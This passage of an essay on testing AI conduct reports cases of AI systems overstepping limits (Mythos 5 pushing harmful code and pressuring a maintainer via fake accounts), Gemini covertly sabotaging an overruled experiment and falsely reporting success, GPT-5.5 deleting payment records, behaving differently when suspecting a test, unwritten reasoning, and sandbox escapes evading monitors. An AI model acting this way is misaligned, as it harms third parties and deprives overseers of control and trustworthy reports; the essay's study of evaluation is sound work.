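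One reply is that engineers don't need to copy the brain's drives because they can reward good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations in twelve areas of life. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They then replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations. The resulting model did better than one given an equal amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was about nine percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three.

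In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%, which is still poor.

This is good evidence that rewards can change a model's conduct well beyond the training examples. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a model rewarded for meeting criteria might learn to be honest or to satisfy whoever is grading it. When the researchers later trained the model to give unsafe medical advice, its other conduct deteriorated less than the comparison model's did, which suggests it had learned something more durable than a habit of pleasing graders.

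The experiment doesn't refute Byrnes's claim that good examples aren't enough without the right rewards, because the engineers supplied the rewards. Byrnes also thinks that language models differ from brains, because pretraining turns what a model reads directly into what it writes. A model that has read a million kind letters will tend to write kind letters without any drive to be kind. His argument therefore applies most strongly to a clean-slate machine that learns mainly from rewards.

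### The model that knew better

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

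The model had described the maintainer as a "persona", meaning a character in the exercise. If it really believed this, its mistake could have been a factual one rather than an ethical one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. On a long task, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted into this summary up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

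With about four added reasons to think that an attack would harm a real person, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would do so and was outside its task. With all sixteen reasons, it still went ahead with the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in only three of 25. A learner motivated by its ethical judgments shouldn't need that prohibition.

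Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the convenient answer that the maintainer was not. In one, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was artificial, though it was released in June 2026. In another, it argued that responsible designers would never let an exercise depend on attacking a real stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one. The model used a correct moral belief, that attacking a real stranger is wrong, to reach a false conclusion about the facts that allowed it to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they had too little information about the training to check.

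Mythos 5 seems to have had an ethical concept that covers cases like this one, since it sorted them correctly when given the facts and asked directly. The replays don't show that it knowingly did wrong, because it may never have considered the question while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm to real people. The comparison also relies on models' self-reports, and the result depends on how the question is worded. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

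*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) points out that overlooking a harm and noticing it but going ahead call for different remedies. In one of the paper's simulations, a company founder asks an assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for help winding up the business. In one run, the assistant sends investors a misleading figure and deletes the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder, but refuses to falsify the board's minutes. In another run, it notices that the figure is misleading and refuses to send it. A reminder to look for harm might help a model that notices it only some of the time, but would do little for one that notices it and goes ahead anyway.

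Acting on a moral verdict can also go wrong. In another of these simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on the grounds that it would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. After its managers overruled it, Gemini secretly replaced a file so that the experiment did nothing, then reported success. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce such failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how often they happen in ordinary use. But the example shows that supervisors need more from a machine than a willingness to act on its verdicts. Because its verdict may be mistaken, it should object openly or refuse when it disagrees with them.

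### What a clean test record is worth

Since good answers don't guarantee good conduct, examiners have to test the conduct itself. Suppose a machine faces 3,000 independent tests and never misbehaves. If it fails in a share p of such cases, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^3000

For p = 0.001 this is about 0.05. A machine that failed in more than 0.1% of cases would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so examiners can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. After any n tests without a failure, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/n. The true rate could be zero, but a rate just below 0.1% would mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million decisions. To lower the limit to one in a million, examiners would need about three million tests without a failure.

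That limit assumes ideal conditions. If the 3,000 tests were 100 stories, each reworded thirty times, and the rewording made no difference, there would effectively be only 100 tests and the limit would be 3%. If the judge who marked the tests missed half of the failures, the limit would double to 0.2%. And if real use included situations unlike any in the tests, the tests would set no limit on the failure rate in those situations. For example, a household robot that had passed 3,000 tests about borrowing might never have faced one about a dying patient.

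Many published tests are much smaller than this. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times per scenario, and a model that never fails in 20 runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%. They say that 20 runs can show that a failure recurs but can't rank models. Good results in one area are also weak evidence of good results in another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many alignment evaluations and found an average correlation of only about 0.1 between evaluations.

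A clean record also doesn't show why a machine behaved well. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios like the one in the July incident, most of them several times. Mythos 5 tried to carry out a full attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 never did in 500 runs. But when GPT-5.5 held back, the main reasons it wrote down were practical obstacles. Opus 5, which attacked in 1% of runs, mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. So Opus 5 looks safer where there are no such obstacles, even though GPT-5.5 had the better record.

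### When the machine suspects a test

The arithmetic also depends on the machine behaving the same in tests as elsewhere. A child may share her toys when she knows a teacher is watching, and seeing her do so a hundred times would tell us little about what she does when the teacher leaves.

Newer models often suspect a test. In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it, and the figure alone doesn't show that suspicion changed what the model did. Suppose, though, that a model had no failures in 3,000 runs, but suspected a test in 96% of them and always behaved well when it did. Only the other 120 runs would show how it behaves when it isn't suspicious. The limit on its failure rate when unsuspicious would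 be 3/120, or 2.5%, which allows 25,000 failures in a million decisions instead of 1,000.

Even in those 120 runs, the model might have suspected a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of one.

There is some direct evidence that awareness matters. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Telling the earlier Fable 5.1 the same thing made little difference, reducing cheating from 57% of runs to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

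It also affects how to read the improvement since Mythos 5, which wrote about possibly being in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's 100-scenario runs. Anthropic's later models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, but they were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. AISI had a similar difficulty with two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

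Suspicion can also make conduct worse. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may decide that nobody will get hurt, which is how Mythos 5 justified its conduct. In the same runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 89% of the time that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it attempted a full attack 32% of the time. It might have behaved better if it had thought the targets were real. But dismissing bad conduct on these grounds is risky, because models sometimes think they are in a simulation when they are doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% for this in OpenAI's internal use.

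Developers could measure whether suspecting a test makes a model behave better or worse, but they don't always report it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2. A judge looked for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The judge found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly says whether those choices were better or worse as a result, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look too good or too bad.

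Examiners have relied on models' written reasoning to answer such questions, but that is also becoming less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. For example, 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. For previously tested models, the limit was problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down may also be able to consider a theft without leaving examiners anything to read.

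### What supervisors could demand

Supervisors can reasonably ask developers to test a machine's verdicts and conduct on the same cases, but not to prove that it will never do wrong, which no test can show. The AISI replays are a good model. Examiners would give the machine the same facts twice, once when asking whether an act is wrong and once during a task that the act would help to finish. Developers would then publish how often the machine condemned the act when asked but did it during the task.

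For each test, developers should report how many separate situations it covers, how often the judge misses a known failure, and the highest failure rate consistent with the result. Supervisors can then compare that rate with the harm a failure would do. A rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable when the failure is a household robot lying about a broken cup, but not when it is a fatal dose of medicine.

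Developers should also run matched tests with and without hints that the machine is being tested. If its behaviour changes, supervisors should give little weight to its good behaviour in the obvious tests. Replaying tasks from real use would make tests harder to recognise, but the replays must not be able to affect anything outside the test. AISI learned the need for this containment from the July incident. It paused its riskiest cyber tests afterwards and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most testing only after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing its test design.

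Outside reviewers should see the full transcripts, including the embarrassing ones, and be free to publish their conclusions. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is sharing its transcripts of the July incident with METR, an independent evaluation group, so that METR can do its own review.

Finally, supervisors should limit what a machine may do to what the evidence supports. A robot with 3,000 clean tests could fetch and return tools, since people can usually fix a mistake with a drill, but it should need a person's permission to sell anything or give anyone medicine. Its developers could extend its powers as its record in real homes grows, because a failure that happens once in 2,000 decisions could easily be missed in 3,000 tests but would happen about 500 times in a million decisions. Someone has to be able to notice those failures, though. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45%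 of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, but supervisors should still ask how many deliberately planted failures a developer's monitoring catches before relying on it to catch real ones.
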